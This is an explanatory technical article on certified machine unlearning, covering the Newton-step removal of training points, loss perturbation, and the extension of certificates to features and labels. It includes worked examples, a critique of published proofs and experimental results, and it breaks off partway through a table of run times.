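# Certified unlearning of features, labels, classes and concepts

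## Certified removal of individual training points

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of some of its training data. Certified unlearning adds a proof that the changed model is statistically close to one trained without those data. Researchers first gave such proofs for deleting single training examples, and later for changing features, labels and whole classes. A harder question is whether such a proof can show that a model lacks a concept, meaning a property or body of knowledge that many examples express and that may not match any column, label or list of documents. The answer depends largely on the proofs' assumptions, which are easiest to see in the original case of one deleted point.

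### Retraining as the standard

Much of the demand for removal comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that a model trained on a record retains its information even after the record is erased from the database. The EDPB (2025), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, lists the memorisation of training data among the obstacles to the right to erasure and describes the available techniques as early-stage academic research. Developers may also have reasons unrelated to privacy to delete data, such as when an attacker has planted poisoned examples or when they had no licence for some of the material.

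The obvious remedy is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. The new model is not trained on the deleted examples, so anything it reveals about them must come from the remaining data. Other removal methods are therefore compared with the retrained reference, which is the model that retraining would produce, or the distribution of models if training is random.

Retraining from scratch after every deletion is expensive. Mercuri and colleagues note that a modern deep learning model can take weeks and millions of dollars to train, and deletion requests may arrive one at a time for years. Exact unlearning methods organise the original training so that retraining takes less computation, for instance by splitting the data into shards and retraining only the part that held the deleted example. Certified removal, the form of certified unlearning that deletes individual points, instead approximates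 the retrained model and proves how close the approximation is.

### The definition

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, put the guarantee in the following form. Write D for the training dataset, x for the example to delete, and D' for the edited dataset, which here is D without x. The training algorithm A involves some randomness, so running it on D gives a probability distribution over models. A removal mechanism M takes the trained model, the dataset and x, and returns a new model. M performs ε-certified removal, for a number ε > 0, if for every dataset D, every x in D and every set S of possible models

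e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ S) / P(A(D') ∈ S) ≤ e^ε.

The numerator is the probability that training on all the data and then removing x gives a model in S. The denominator is the probability that retraining without x gives a model in S. An ε of 0 makes the two distributions identical, an ε of 0.1 lets the probabilities differ by up to about 10%, and an ε of 1 lets one be up to about 2.7 times the other.

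A weaker version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, adds a small allowance δ > 0 and requires both

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D') ∈ S) + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. Roughly, δ is the probability with which the stricter bound may fail.

The parameters ε and δ limit how well an adversary can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the adversary's problem as a statistical test of whether a given model came from retraining or from unlearning. If the adversary tolerates a 5% chance of mistaking a retrained model for an unlearned one, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no test can recognise an unlearned model more than about 13.6% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 5.5%, barely above the 5% that guessing would achieve.

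Updated parameters can lie very close to the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted point, as Guo and colleagues show with a small regression problem. The dataset has d examples, where the input of example i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and its target is i. A linear regressor that starts from zero weights, or that is penalized for large ones, puts a non-zero weight on position i if example i was in the data and a weight of exactly zero otherwise. If an approximate method deletes example 3 by shrinking the third weight to 0.001, the parameters are extremely close to those of the retrained model, but anyone who looks at the third weight can tell that example 3 was in the data. Retraining gives a zero weight with probability 1 and the approximate method gives it with probability 0, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. A smaller leftover weight would still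 reveal the example, so hiding it requires randomness.

The measure of closeness between distributions comes from differential privacy. A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any single example changes the probability of any set of trained models by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ in some versions of the definition. Developers usually achieve this by adding enough noise during training to mask the largest effect any one example could have.

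A differentially private model satisfies certified removal without a removal step, because no single training example has much influence on it. Guo and colleagues place this approach, which greatly reduces accuracy, at one end of a spectrum and full retraining at the other. Certified removal does not require differential privacy, though. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by looking up the closest of its stored training examples. It is not differentially private, but deleting a stored example removes that example's influence completely.

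Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, trace the difference between differential privacy and certified removal to what each has to hide. Differential privacy compares any two neighbouring datasets. Certified removal compares two ways of reaching a model of the same retained set (the examples that stay), so the noise has to mask only the forget set (the examples that go). They conclude that a valid certificate need not protect the people whose data remain. Retraining is the right standard for the deleted data, but it can be a poor one for the remaining data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that for certain tasks that are secure as long as nobody deletes anything, a mechanism that reproduces perfect retraining lets an attacker who controls only a tiny number of data points reconstruct almost the entire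 dataset by issuing deletion requests.

Later authors also disagree about which model to use as the reference. Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a plainly retrained one, which requires that training be random. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, prefer a 2021 definition by Sekhari and colleagues, which compares it with a model trained on D' and then put through the same unlearning procedure with an empty request. This definition also works when training is deterministic and only the unlearning step adds noise. Values of ε under the two definitions are not automatically comparable.

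### The Newton step

Guo and colleagues built a mechanism for linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. For n examples with feature vectors xᵢ and targets yᵢ, training minimises

L(w; D) = Σᵢ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where w is the vector of weights, ℓ is the loss on one example and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes L strongly convex. Its graph is a bowl that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and so it has exactly one lowest point, ŵ.

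Suppose the last example, (xₙ, yₙ), is the one to delete. At ŵ the gradient of the full loss is zero, because the pulls of all the examples and of the penalty cancel. Without the last example and its share of the penalty, they no longer do. The gradient of the remaining loss at ŵ is −Δ, where

Δ = λŵ + ∇ℓ(ŵᵀxₙ, yₙ).

The mechanism restores the balance with a single second-order update, also known as a Newton step:

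w⁻ = ŵ + H⁻¹Δ.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the loss on D' at ŵ. The step replaces the remaining loss with its quadratic approximation at ŵ and moves to the minimum of that approximation. Statisticians have long called H⁻¹Δ the influence function of the deleted point, an estimate of how much that point changes the fitted model. The Hessian takes the most computation, but the developer can compute most of it before any request arrives. At removal time, the developer then only has to invert a d × d matrix, where d is the number of features.

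For least-squares regression, the Newton step is exact because the squared loss is quadratic, so its Hessian H does not depend on w. Deleting the point leaves a gradient of −Δ at ŵ. Moving by H⁻¹Δ changes the gradient by H·H⁻¹Δ = Δ, which brings it to zero. The updated weights therefore equal the retrained weights, so ε is 0 and no noise is needed.

Logistic regression, the standard linear method for classification, has a curvature that changes from place to place, and there the step misses slightly. The gradient residual measures the miss. It is the gradient of the loss on D' at the updated weights, and under strong convexity it is zero only at the retrained optimum. Guo and colleagues prove that

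‖∇L(w⁻; D')‖ ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n−1)).

In this bound, n is the number of training examples before the deletion, and λ is the penalty strength from the training loss. C is an upper limit on the length of the gradient of ℓ for any single example at any weights. The constant γ is the Lipschitz constant of ℓ'', the second derivative of ℓ in its first argument, so two inputs a distance t apart give second derivatives at most γt apart. The theorem also assumes feature vectors of length at most 1.

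The proof uses Taylor's theorem to write the residual as the difference between the Hessian at some point along the step and the Hessian at ŵ, multiplied by the step H⁻¹Δ. Each of the n−1 remaining examples contributes at most γ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ to that difference, so the residual is at most γ(n−1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖². The length of Δ is at most 2C, since the penalty keeps ‖ŵ‖ below C/λ. The curvature is at least λ(n−1), so the step has length at most 2C/(λ(n−1)). Substituting this into the residual inequality gives the bound 4γC²/(λ²(n−1)).

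### Hiding what is left

The direction of even a small residual can reveal the deleted example, as the leftover weight did in the regression on basis vectors. Guo and colleagues therefore use loss perturbation, a technique from differential privacy. Before training, the developer draws a random vector b, adds the linear term bᵀw to the loss, and keeps b secret.

This works because the updated weights w⁻ are the exact optimum for a slightly different perturbation, b − u instead of b, where u is the gradient residual of the perturbed loss after the Newton step. An observer who sees w⁻ cannot tell whether it came from an update with noise b or from retraining with noise b − u. If u is small compared with the spread of the noise, the two explanations are almost equally likely, and ε bounds how much their likelihoods can differ.

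For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the result is (ε, δ)-certified removal as long as the residual is no longer than the noise budget σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). At δ = 10⁻⁴, c is about 4.4, so a developer who trains with σ = 10 and promises ε = 1 can allow a total residual of up to about 2.3. Noise whose density falls off exponentially with the length of b gives the stricter guarantee without δ.

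Each removal uses part of the budget. In the worst case the residuals add up, so T successive removals leave a residual of at most T times the single-point bound. Removing several points in one step gives a larger bound, which grows as the square of their number. For every request, the algorithm computes the Newton step, adds a bound on its residual to a running total, and compares the total with the budget, σε/c. If the total is within the budget, the algorithm applies the update. Otherwise, the developer retrains from scratch on the remaining data with a fresh b and resets the total to zero.

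One step in the published proof calls for caution because it calculates the distribution of b − u as if u were independent of b, but in the mechanism u depends on b through ŵ. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) reports related problems in proofs that loss perturbation gives differential privacy. Some of those proofs mishandle the dependence on the noise vector, and several rely on the model being linear without stating it. That criticism does not cover the removal theorem.

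### What happened on MNIST

The single-point bound is valid but usually far too pessimistic. For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n−1)). With 10,001 examples and λ = 0.001 it equals 100, more than forty times the budget of 2.3 in the example above, so the developer could not certify even one removal. Guo and colleagues therefore derived a second bound, γ‖X‖·‖H⁻¹Δ‖·‖XH⁻¹Δ‖, from quantities the algorithm already has, where X is the matrix of the remaining feature vectors. This bound uses the actual step for the point being removed instead of the longest step that any point could cause.

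They compared the worst-case and data-dependent bounds on MNIST handwritten digits, using a logistic regression that separates 3s from 8s and δ = 10⁻⁴. The worst-case bounds were several orders of magnitude larger, and so allowed several orders of magnitude fewer removals for a given budget. Even the data-dependent bound was well above the true residual, so much of the noise in a certified model is there because the bound is loose, not because of error left by the update. A removal took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for a full training run.

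A larger σ or λ allows more removals before retraining but lowers test accuracy. Raising σ pushes the model away from its best fit, and at high values of λ the penalty dominates the loss. With the number of supported removals held at 100, a looser ε allowed less noise and gave better accuracy. A developer has to choose σ and λ before training, and so has to guess how many people will ask for deletion.

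Guo and colleagues also sorted the digits by the length of the step H⁻¹Δ that their removal requires. The ten with the longest steps were oddly shaped 3s and 8s, and the ten with the shortest looked typical. They suggest that atypical digits are harder to remove because the model tends to memorise the details of outliers, while a typical 3 has many similar examples in the retained set that keep the weights from changing much. Benarroch and colleagues later measured how much the required noise varies between points on a different task, predicting depth in photographs of rooms by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Across five representative points, the noise needed for the same certificate varied by a factor of about ten. Across all 38,400 training points, the noise level that covers every point was a median of 11 times the level fitted to the individual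 point. Their method adds noise during unlearning and not to the training loss, but with either approach, noise set for the worst case is more than most points need.

Heinzler and colleagues found a similar gap between worst-case and actual curvature. A worst-case analysis assumes the loss has only the curvature that the penalty guarantees, but the retained data usually add much more. The noise needed after a Newton step shrinks with the cube of the ratio between actual and guaranteed curvature, so if the data make the loss ten times as curved as the penalty alone would, the noise falls by a factor of a thousand. In their MNIST experiments with a weak penalty, the classifier was close to guessing when the noise was based on the worst case, but approached the accuracy of retraining when the noise was based on the retained data.

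### What the proof needs

The argument needs a strongly convex loss. Without a single minimum, a zero gradient no longer identifies the retrained model, and the residual no longer measures the distance from it. Guo and colleagues state that their method does not support non-convex losses, which excludes the training of deep networks, though it can cover a linear model on top of features from a network that never saw the private data. Training must also reach the minimum, because the mechanism assumes that the gradient at ŵ is zero before the deletion. If training stops early, the leftover gradient adds to the residual. Benarroch and colleagues tested this with ridge regression, where the Newton step is exact at the optimum. After 1,000 training steps, the certificate had an ε of about 4,000, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. It became competitive only after some 5,000 steps.

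The constants C, γ and λ must also be known in advance and stay moderate. Logistic regression on feature vectors of bounded length is a favourable case. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, studied models with about as many parameters as examples. In that regime the total penalty stays fixed as the data grow, so λ as defined above shrinks like 1/n, and the single-point bound rises with n instead of falling. They concluded that one Newton step is not enough there, even for a single point, because noise strong enough to hide its error also ruins the predictions. Two steps are enough. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that near the optimum each further step roughly squares the remaining error. Each step also requires computing the derivatives again and solving another linear system. Pandey and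 colleagues replied that the second step is needed only because of how certified removal was defined. Under a certificate designed for Gaussian noise, one step is enough in the same regime. Both results hold with high probability over random data, not for every possible dataset.

Finally, the developer must specify exactly which data to remove. The formula for Δ uses the deleted example's features and label, and the certificate compares the result with retraining on a dataset that lacks only that example. If a near-duplicate of a deleted photograph remains in the retained set, the certificate still holds, but both the updated model and the retrained reference may still recognise the person. The proof does not require the edit to be a deletion, but the developer must be able to specify the edited dataset D' before computing any derivatives.

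## Extending the update to features and labels

Deleting whole examples can remove far more than a request covers. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) give the example of a celebrity's leaked home address shared in thousands of posts. Deleting all these posts would also discard a lot of harmless text and make the model worse. Sharding helps little because the posts will fall into many different shards. With 20 shards, 150 changed examples will almost certainly affect every shard, so the developer has to retrain everything.

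Warnecke and colleagues keep the examples and edit them. A Newton step depends only on the loss before and after the edit, so the edit can change a column or a label as well as delete an example.

### From a request to an edited dataset

Each training example is a pair z = (x, y) of a feature vector and a label. A request specifies a set Z of affected examples and a changed version z̃ of each. The edited dataset D' is D with Z replaced by Z̃, the set of changed versions. If Z̃ is empty, this is ordinary deletion.

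To replace feature values, the developer overwrites the chosen entries of x and keeps the label. A random string of digits might replace a credit card number, or a neutral value might replace race or gender in a credit scoring system. The new value can differ between examples. To replace labels, the developer keeps x and chooses a new y from the labels the model already uses. A single request can change both features and labels, and for a language model it usually has to, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Each digit of a leaked phone number is first a label and then part of the input for the digits that follow.

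Read literally, the paper's set notation pairs every affected example with every new value. The sensible reading, which the proofs assume, is that each affected example gets one replacement, so D' is the same size as D.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes this kind of replacement as unlearning the influence of the old examples and relearning that of the new ones. The retrained reference model therefore learns from the replacements too. If a clinic overwrites some patients' ages with 0, the reference model is trained on records that list those patients' ages as 0.

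### Revoking a column

Feature revocation removes a column from the data and the corresponding weights from the model. This shortens the weight vector, so the update scheme does not apply directly, because it adds a vector of the same length as the original weights. Warnecke and colleagues therefore set the column to zero wherever it is nonzero, compute the update, and then delete the column's weights.

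Their Lemma 1 justifies setting a feature to zero instead of removing it in models that use the input only through the product wᵀx. A zero entry adds nothing to this product, whatever its weight, and neither does a missing entry. The loss on every example is therefore the same in both cases, and so is the training objective for the remaining weights. The short proof does not cover the weight on the zeroed column, which no longer affects the loss on any example. With a squared penalty, which treats each weight separately, training brings this weight to zero or, under loss perturbation, to a random value that does not affect the other weights.

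*Forgetting Any Data at Any Time* (Wang and Wang, 2025) describes the same operation in the model y = ax₁ + bx₂ + c. Forgetting x₁ means subtracting the term ax₁ and then refitting b and c, because their values were fitted with x₁ in the model. The paper studies vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different features of the same people and train a model together. When one organisation withdraws, its features have to be removed.

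The lemma holds only if the input enters the model linearly. This is true of the first layer of an ordinary neural network, so the two training objectives are still equal, but a non-convex objective can have many minima, and two training runs may end in different ones. The lemma fails for a model that looks up a learned vector for each category code, because 0 is then a code like any other. The feature's column must also be zero in every row. If the developer zeroes it for only some people, the result is a feature replacement, and the model still treats 0 as a measurement.

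According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023), the method suits tabular data but offers no effective solution for image features. One likely reason is that a face or number plate occupies different pixels in different pictures, so it has no fixed column to revoke as a tabular feature does.

### The two updates

The training loss is

L(w; D) = Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + bᵀw,

where b is the random vector of loss perturbation. Here λ is the total strength of the penalty, which Guo and colleagues write as λn. At the trained weights ŵ the gradient of L is zero. Swapping Z for Z̃ changes it by

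G = Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, ŵ) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, ŵ),

where the first sum runs over Z̃ and the second over Z. G is therefore the gradient of the edited loss at the old weights, and computing it takes only the affected examples and their replacements.

To derive the updates, Warnecke and colleagues introduce the edit gradually. Let t be a number between 0 and 1, and add to the original loss t times the difference between the losses on Z̃ and on Z. At t = 0 this is the original loss and at t = 1 it is the edited one. For small t, a small move v away from ŵ changes the combined loss by about t·Gᵀv, because the original loss is flat at ŵ. The loss falls fastest when v points in the direction opposite to G, which gives the first-order update:

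w = ŵ − τG.

The argument determines the direction of the update but not its size, so the developer has to choose the unlearning rate τ using a separate measure of whether the unlearning has worked. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected examples would follow only their gradient, whereas this update also reverses the gradient of the original examples. The update works for any differentiable loss.

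The second-order update comes from the condition that the gradient is zero at the new minimum, w_t. Expanding that condition around ŵ gives

0 ≈ tG + (H_D + tA)(w_t − ŵ).

H_D is the Hessian of the original loss at ŵ, and A is the amount by which the edit changes it. For small t the distance w_t − ŵ is itself roughly proportional to t, so the term tA(w_t − ŵ) is of order t², and Warnecke and colleagues drop it. Solving for w_t and setting t = 1 gives

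w = ŵ − H_D⁻¹G.

Dropping the term is harmless when t is tiny, but the update sets t to 1. The Hessian of the edited loss at ŵ is then H_D' = H_D + A, so keeping the term gives w = ŵ − H_D'⁻¹G. This is the Newton step of Guo and colleagues applied to a new kind of edit.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) gives the two formulas different names, although other authors often use the names interchangeably. An influence function uses the Hessian of the original loss, while a Newton step uses the Hessian after the change. Influence functions are popular because the inverse Hessian can be computed once and reused for any number of requests. If a request deletes a few examples out of many thousands, the change in the Hessian, A, is small and the two formulas nearly agree. Revoking a column can change every example, and then A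 may be as large as the Hessian itself.

### A worked example with two features

The following example is small enough to check by hand. It does not come from Warnecke and colleagues or from any other paper.

Let s be the column to revoke and p a proxy, meaning a remaining feature correlated with s. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the target is y = s. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples, with a penalty too small to matter. Least squares gives weights of 1 on s and 0 on p, because s alone predicts y perfectly.

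If s is set to zero in every example, the model with the old weights predicts 0 for everyone, so its error on each example is −s, where s is the original value. The gradient is 0 for the weight on s and −0.8, the average of p·(−s), for the weight on p, so G = (0, −0.8). Retraining without s would give p a weight of 0.8, the average of p·y divided by the average of p².

With the edited data's Hessian, the curvature for the weight on p is the average of p², which is 1. The weights on p and s don't interact, because s is now zero everywhere. The step for p is 0.8/1, so p ends up with a weight of 0.8, as in retraining. Only the penalty still contributes curvature for the weight on s, and the step takes this weight to zero.

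The original data's Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Its inverse has 1/0.36 on the diagonal and −0.8/0.36 off it. The step −H_D⁻¹G is therefore about −1.78 for s and +2.22 for p, which makes the weights −0.78 and 2.22. Deleting the column s then leaves p with a weight of 2.22, nearly three times the right value.

The step is too long because the original Hessian is computed from data in which s and p vary together. In that data, a large increase in the weight on p raises the loss only slightly if a decrease in the weight on s cancels most of its effect. After s is revoked, this cancellation is no longer possible. The mean squared error is 0.36 for the retrained model and 2.38 for the updated model, whose weight on p is 2.22. Deleting s and leaving the weight on p at zero, with no update, would have given an error of 1.

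For a general correlation r, retraining gives p a weight of r, while the update with the original Hessian gives it r/(1 − r²). The overshoot grows as the revoked column and its proxy become more correlated, from a factor of 1.1 at r = 0.3 to 2.8 at r = 0.8 and about 50 at r = 0.99.

Zeroing a column can make a step based on the full Hessian too long, because it removes the column's interaction with the other columns as well as curvature. Research on deleting examples would suggest the opposite error. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that influence functions consistently underestimate the effect of deleting a group of examples, while a single Newton step tracks it well. Deleting examples removes curvature, so a step based on the full Hessian is too short.

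Rubinstein and Hopkins derive error rates for deleting examples from logistic regression with Gaussian features. When k random examples out of n are deleted and the model has d features, the Newton step's weights differ from the retrained weights by about kd/n² on average, up to logarithmic factors. If d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is about √(d/k) times as large. Their theorem assumes that k and d are well below √n, so it does not cover revoking a feature that is non-zero in most rows.

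Even the correct update gives p a weight that the old model did not have. So unlearning one feature can mean learning to rely on another, and the model still passes a certificate that compares it with retraining, however much p may reveal about s. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove a stronger result for deleted examples. In their construction, a small nonlinear model trained on all the data relies on an easy shortcut. If an arbitrarily small fraction of the examples is deleted, the retrained model relies on a feature that the full model never learned, and the shortcut's share becomes negligible.

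### Which Hessian the paper uses

Equation 8, the paper's second-order update, uses the Hessian of the original data, D. The equation itself refers only to the loss at the trained weights, but the derivation in the appendix and the explanation of how to approximate the inverse Hessian both write out the Hessian on D. The pseudocode, Algorithm 1, draws its batches from D' instead. It is weak evidence of what the experiments ran, though, because it also omits the minus sign of the second-order update. The version that Warnecke and colleagues published at the NDSS security conference in 2023 omits both the derivation and the pseudocode, so its readers cannot tell which data the Hessian uses.

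The proof of the certificate requires the Hessian to be computed on the edited data D'. It compares the Hessian at ŵ with the Hessian at another point along the step, both summed over the examples of D'. With the original Hessian, the residual would contain an extra term, −A·H_D⁻¹G, that the proof does not bound. In the two-feature example, this term is the whole error. A squared loss has the same Hessian at all weights, so the residual should be zero by the theorem, but the step with the original Hessian leaves a residual of 2.22 − 0.80 = 1.42 per example.

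Warnecke and colleagues point out that a developer can compute the inverse Hessian in advance and answer each request with a single matrix-vector product, with some loss of accuracy. For feature changes, the theorem does not cover this faster version, because a Hessian computed before the request arrives is based on the original data.

### The certificate

Certified unlearning extends the definition of certified removal from deletions to arbitrary edits. An unlearning method U receives the trained model A(D) along with D and D', and its output must satisfy the same ε or (ε, δ) inequalities relative to A(D') for all D and D'. In practice, the developer fixes a maximum size of edit before training, and the certificate holds up to that size. Without a limit, the method would have to turn a model of any dataset into a model of any other. Warnecke and colleagues note that such a method could replace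 every learning algorithm, which is impossible.

Theorem 1 bounds the gradient residual by the size of the edit. It uses |Z|, the number of affected examples, and M, the sum over the edited features of the largest change to each. The loss must be strictly convex and twice differentiable and the penalty quadratic, and no feature vector may be longer than 1. *SoK* (2026), a survey, accordingly files the method under unlearning that is certifiable only for convex losses. The theorem also needs three constants. K_z limits how fast the gradient of ℓ at ŵ changes with the example, K limits how fast it changes with the weights, and γ limits how fast the Hessian of ℓ changes with the weights. The bounds on the residual, as printed, are

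first-order update: (1 + τKn) · K_z M|Z|

second-order update: γ · (K_z M|Z|)² / λ².

Both proofs start from the fact that each affected example changes the gradient by at most K_z M, so the length of G is at most K_z M|Z|.

The first-order bound is smallest at τ = 0, when there is no update, so it doesn't show that the update helps, and a certificate based on it needs enough noise to hide the entire edit. A more careful argument does show a benefit. After the update the residual is (I − τH)G, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the edited loss at some point along the step. The eigenvalues of H lie between λ and Kn + λ, so any τ up to 1/(Kn + λ) reduces the residual to at most 1 − τλ times its original size. For logistic regression, where K = 1/4, with 10,000 examples and λ = 10, the largest guaranteed reduction is about 0.4%, though the actual reduction may be much larger.

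As with deletion, the residual of the second-order update is at most proportional to the square of the step's length, and the step's length is at most ‖G‖/λ. The bound on the residual therefore grows with the square of ‖G‖, and so with the square of both the number of affected examples and the size of the change.

The last step of the printed proof contains a slip. When the weights move, the curvature changes for every example in D', including those that the request left alone, so the sum has n terms. The paper writes |Z| where n should stand, and then drops that factor too in the final line. The argument actually supports the bound

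n · γ · (K_z M|Z|)² / λ²,

which agrees with the factor of n − 1 in the corresponding step of Guo and colleagues.

A one-weight example, again not from the paper, confirms that the factor is necessary. The loss is |wx − y|³/6 and λ = 1. The data are 10,000 examples with x = 1 and y = 0, and one with x = 0 and y = 0.1, so the best weight is 0. If the last x changes from 0 to 1, the Newton step with the edited Hessian moves the weight to about 0.0045 and leaves a residual of about 0.10, ten times the printed bound of about 0.01.

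The factor can determine whether a certificate is possible. In the earlier example of a logistic regression with about 10,000 examples, λ = 10 and a residual budget of 2.3, an edit with K_z M|Z| = 1 gives 0.0025 under the printed formula, which is within the budget, and 25 under the corrected one, which is more than ten times the budget. The error does not affect the paper's measurements, because the experiments estimate the residual from sampled edits instead of using the formula. A developer who wants a proof could adapt the data-dependent bound that Guo and colleagues derived for deletion. The same algebra works for linear models with edited features, as long as both the Hessian and the data matrix come from D'.

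The quadratic growth also makes some requests much harder to certify than others. Suppose a column's entries are never larger than 0.1. If the column stands for a name that occurs in 10 of 10,000 emails, revoking it gives M|Z| = 1. If the column is non-zero in every example, as one for age might be, M|Z| is 1,000 and the bound is a million times larger. Splitting a request into T equal batches reduces the total bound to 1/T of the original, because each batch's bound is T² times smaller, but the developer then has to compute a new Hessian for every batch.

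The rule for setting the noise is the same as for deletion, solved for σ. If the residual is at most R for every edit the developer wants to support, the Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of σ = cR/ε, with the same c as before. Under the second-order bound, R grows with the square of the number of affected examples, so supporting edits to ten times as many examples requires a hundred times the noise.

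The rule also relies on the doubtful step in the deletion proof that treats the residual as independent of the noise b. Feature changes add a further dependence on b, because Theorem 1 defines K_z at the trained weights ŵ, which depend on b. For logistic regression, K_z can be as large as 1 + ‖ŵ‖/4. A rigorous certificate would need a bound on ‖ŵ‖ that holds for every value of b.

As with deletion, differential privacy makes an update unnecessary, but the stated ε holds only when D and D' differ in one example. ε grows, and the guarantee weakens, in proportion to the number of examples that change. An ε of 0.1 for one example becomes 1,000 for removing a column that is non-zero in 10,000 examples.

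### What the proof covers for labels

The paper claims certified unlearning for both features and labels, but Theorem 1 measures an edit only by its changes to features, and there is no separate theorem for labels. One nearly follows from the proofs in Appendix D. Lemma 2, which bounds the length of G, holds for any change to the pair z = (x, y) up to a given size, and M appears only in its last line. Replacing M with the largest label change gives a bound for labels, provided that K_z also limits how fast the gradient changes with the label. The rest of the proof is the same, including the missing factor of n.

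Label flips are easier to bound in logistic regression with labels −1 and +1 than in the general case. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label y. The example's gradient is −(1 − q)yx before the flip and qyx after it, so the flip adds yx, whatever the weights are. The length of G is then at most the number of flipped labels, and the difficulty with K_z disappears. One flip is an edit of the same size as the one in the budget example above.

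The example's Hessian is q(1 − q)xxᵀ for both labels, so changing the label leaves the Hessian unchanged, and a developer can safely use an inverse computed in advance. The same is true of least squares, where the Hessian does not depend on the targets. In these two standard models, the discrepancy between Equation 8 and the proof therefore matters for feature changes but not for label changes.

A certificate for unlearning a label is relative to the replacement label. Suppose a face classifier is trained to recognize ten people, and one of them, Alice, asks the developer to unlearn her name as the label of a photograph. The developer could replace it with any of the other nine names. Each choice gives a different D' and a different retrained reference, and the developer could obtain a valid certificate for any of them. If the new label is Bob, the certificate guarantees a model close to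 one trained to identify this face as Bob.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* defines label correction as replacing a mistaken label with the correct one. In a privacy request, the label to be forgotten is often true, so there is no obvious replacement. If there are only two possible labels, flipping a person's label can reveal the old one to anyone who knows about the flip and can infer the new label from the model. Deleting the whole example avoids this, but the model then loses the example's features as well.

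## Accuracy and cost of certified feature and label unlearning

The noise required for a certificate reduces accuracy. Warnecke and colleagues measured this loss on four logistic regression models, which detect spam, detect Android malware, predict income and predict diabetes. All four certified tests changed features. Their only tests that changed labels used neural networks and had no certificate.

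### Four logistic regressions

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 33,716 | 4,902 | revoke columns for personal names |
| Malware | 49,226 | 2,081 | revoke columns for URLs found in apps |
| Adult | 48,842 | 81 | set marital status, sex or race to 0 for some people |
| Diabetis | 768 | 8 | set age, body mass index or sex to 0 for some people |

Warnecke and colleagues trained each model on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random choices of features to change. They fixed ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.01. With these values, the rule for Gaussian noise, σ = cR/ε, requires a standard deviation about 32 times the limit R on the gradient residual.

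Accuracy fell as the number of affected features grew, moderately on Adult and Diabetis and steeply on Spam and Malware. The second-order update did best overall, and its accuracy stayed close to that of retraining for up to 60 affected features. Most of the other methods, including the first-order update and fine-tuning on the corrected data, lost accuracy at 20 or fewer. These methods leave larger residuals, about ten times larger on three of the four datasets, so they need more noise for the same certificate. Sharding almost matched retraining on Adult and Diabetis but did worst on Spam and Malware, where the vote among its sub-models was unstable.

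Most of this loss comes from the noise, not the missing information. The spam filter's accuracy, for example, depended little on the names that had to be removed. In a separate test without noise, and so without a certificate, both updates lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on every dataset with 120 affected features.

The steep fall in accuracy on Spam and Malware may be due to their many features or to larger edits, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The noise vector has one entry per weight, so for the same σ it is about 25 times as long on Spam as on Diabetis. But each affected feature on Spam and Malware is also a whole column. Diabetis has only eight columns, so its tests with 100 affected features must count individual values. Revoking a full column from Adult might also reduce accuracy sharply.

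Splitting an edit into ten smaller updates reduced the residuals sharply, especially on Adult and Diabetis, but it raised accuracy only slightly and made the second-order update take ten times as long.

### A residual limit from 100 samples

The certificate holds only if R is a true upper limit for every edit the certificate covers. Warnecke and colleagues estimated R from the residuals of 100 randomly sampled combinations of features instead of taking it from their theorem.

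This replaces a guarantee for every edit with a statistical estimate for typical ones. If R is the largest of the 100 sampled residuals, the residual for another random combination has about a 1% chance of exceeding it. If R is their average, which the paper does not rule out, the residuals for perhaps half of all requests would exceed it. Real requests are also unlikely to resemble random draws. A common name appears in many more emails than a rare one, and the bound on the residual grows with the square of the number of affected examples.

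A request whose residual exceeds R weakens the certificate but doesn't void it. For a fixed amount of noise, ε grows in proportion to the residual, so a residual of twice R gives an ε of 0.2 instead of 0.1. However, a developer who relies on the sampled limit won't know when a request has exceeded it. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem for deletions by computing a bound for each actual request.

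### Run times

The speed-up factors in the paper's text differ from those in its table, and several do not match the measured times. The times, measured for 100 affected features, are more informative.

| Dataset | Retraining | First-order update | Second-order update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1.52 s | 0.04 s | 5.42 s |
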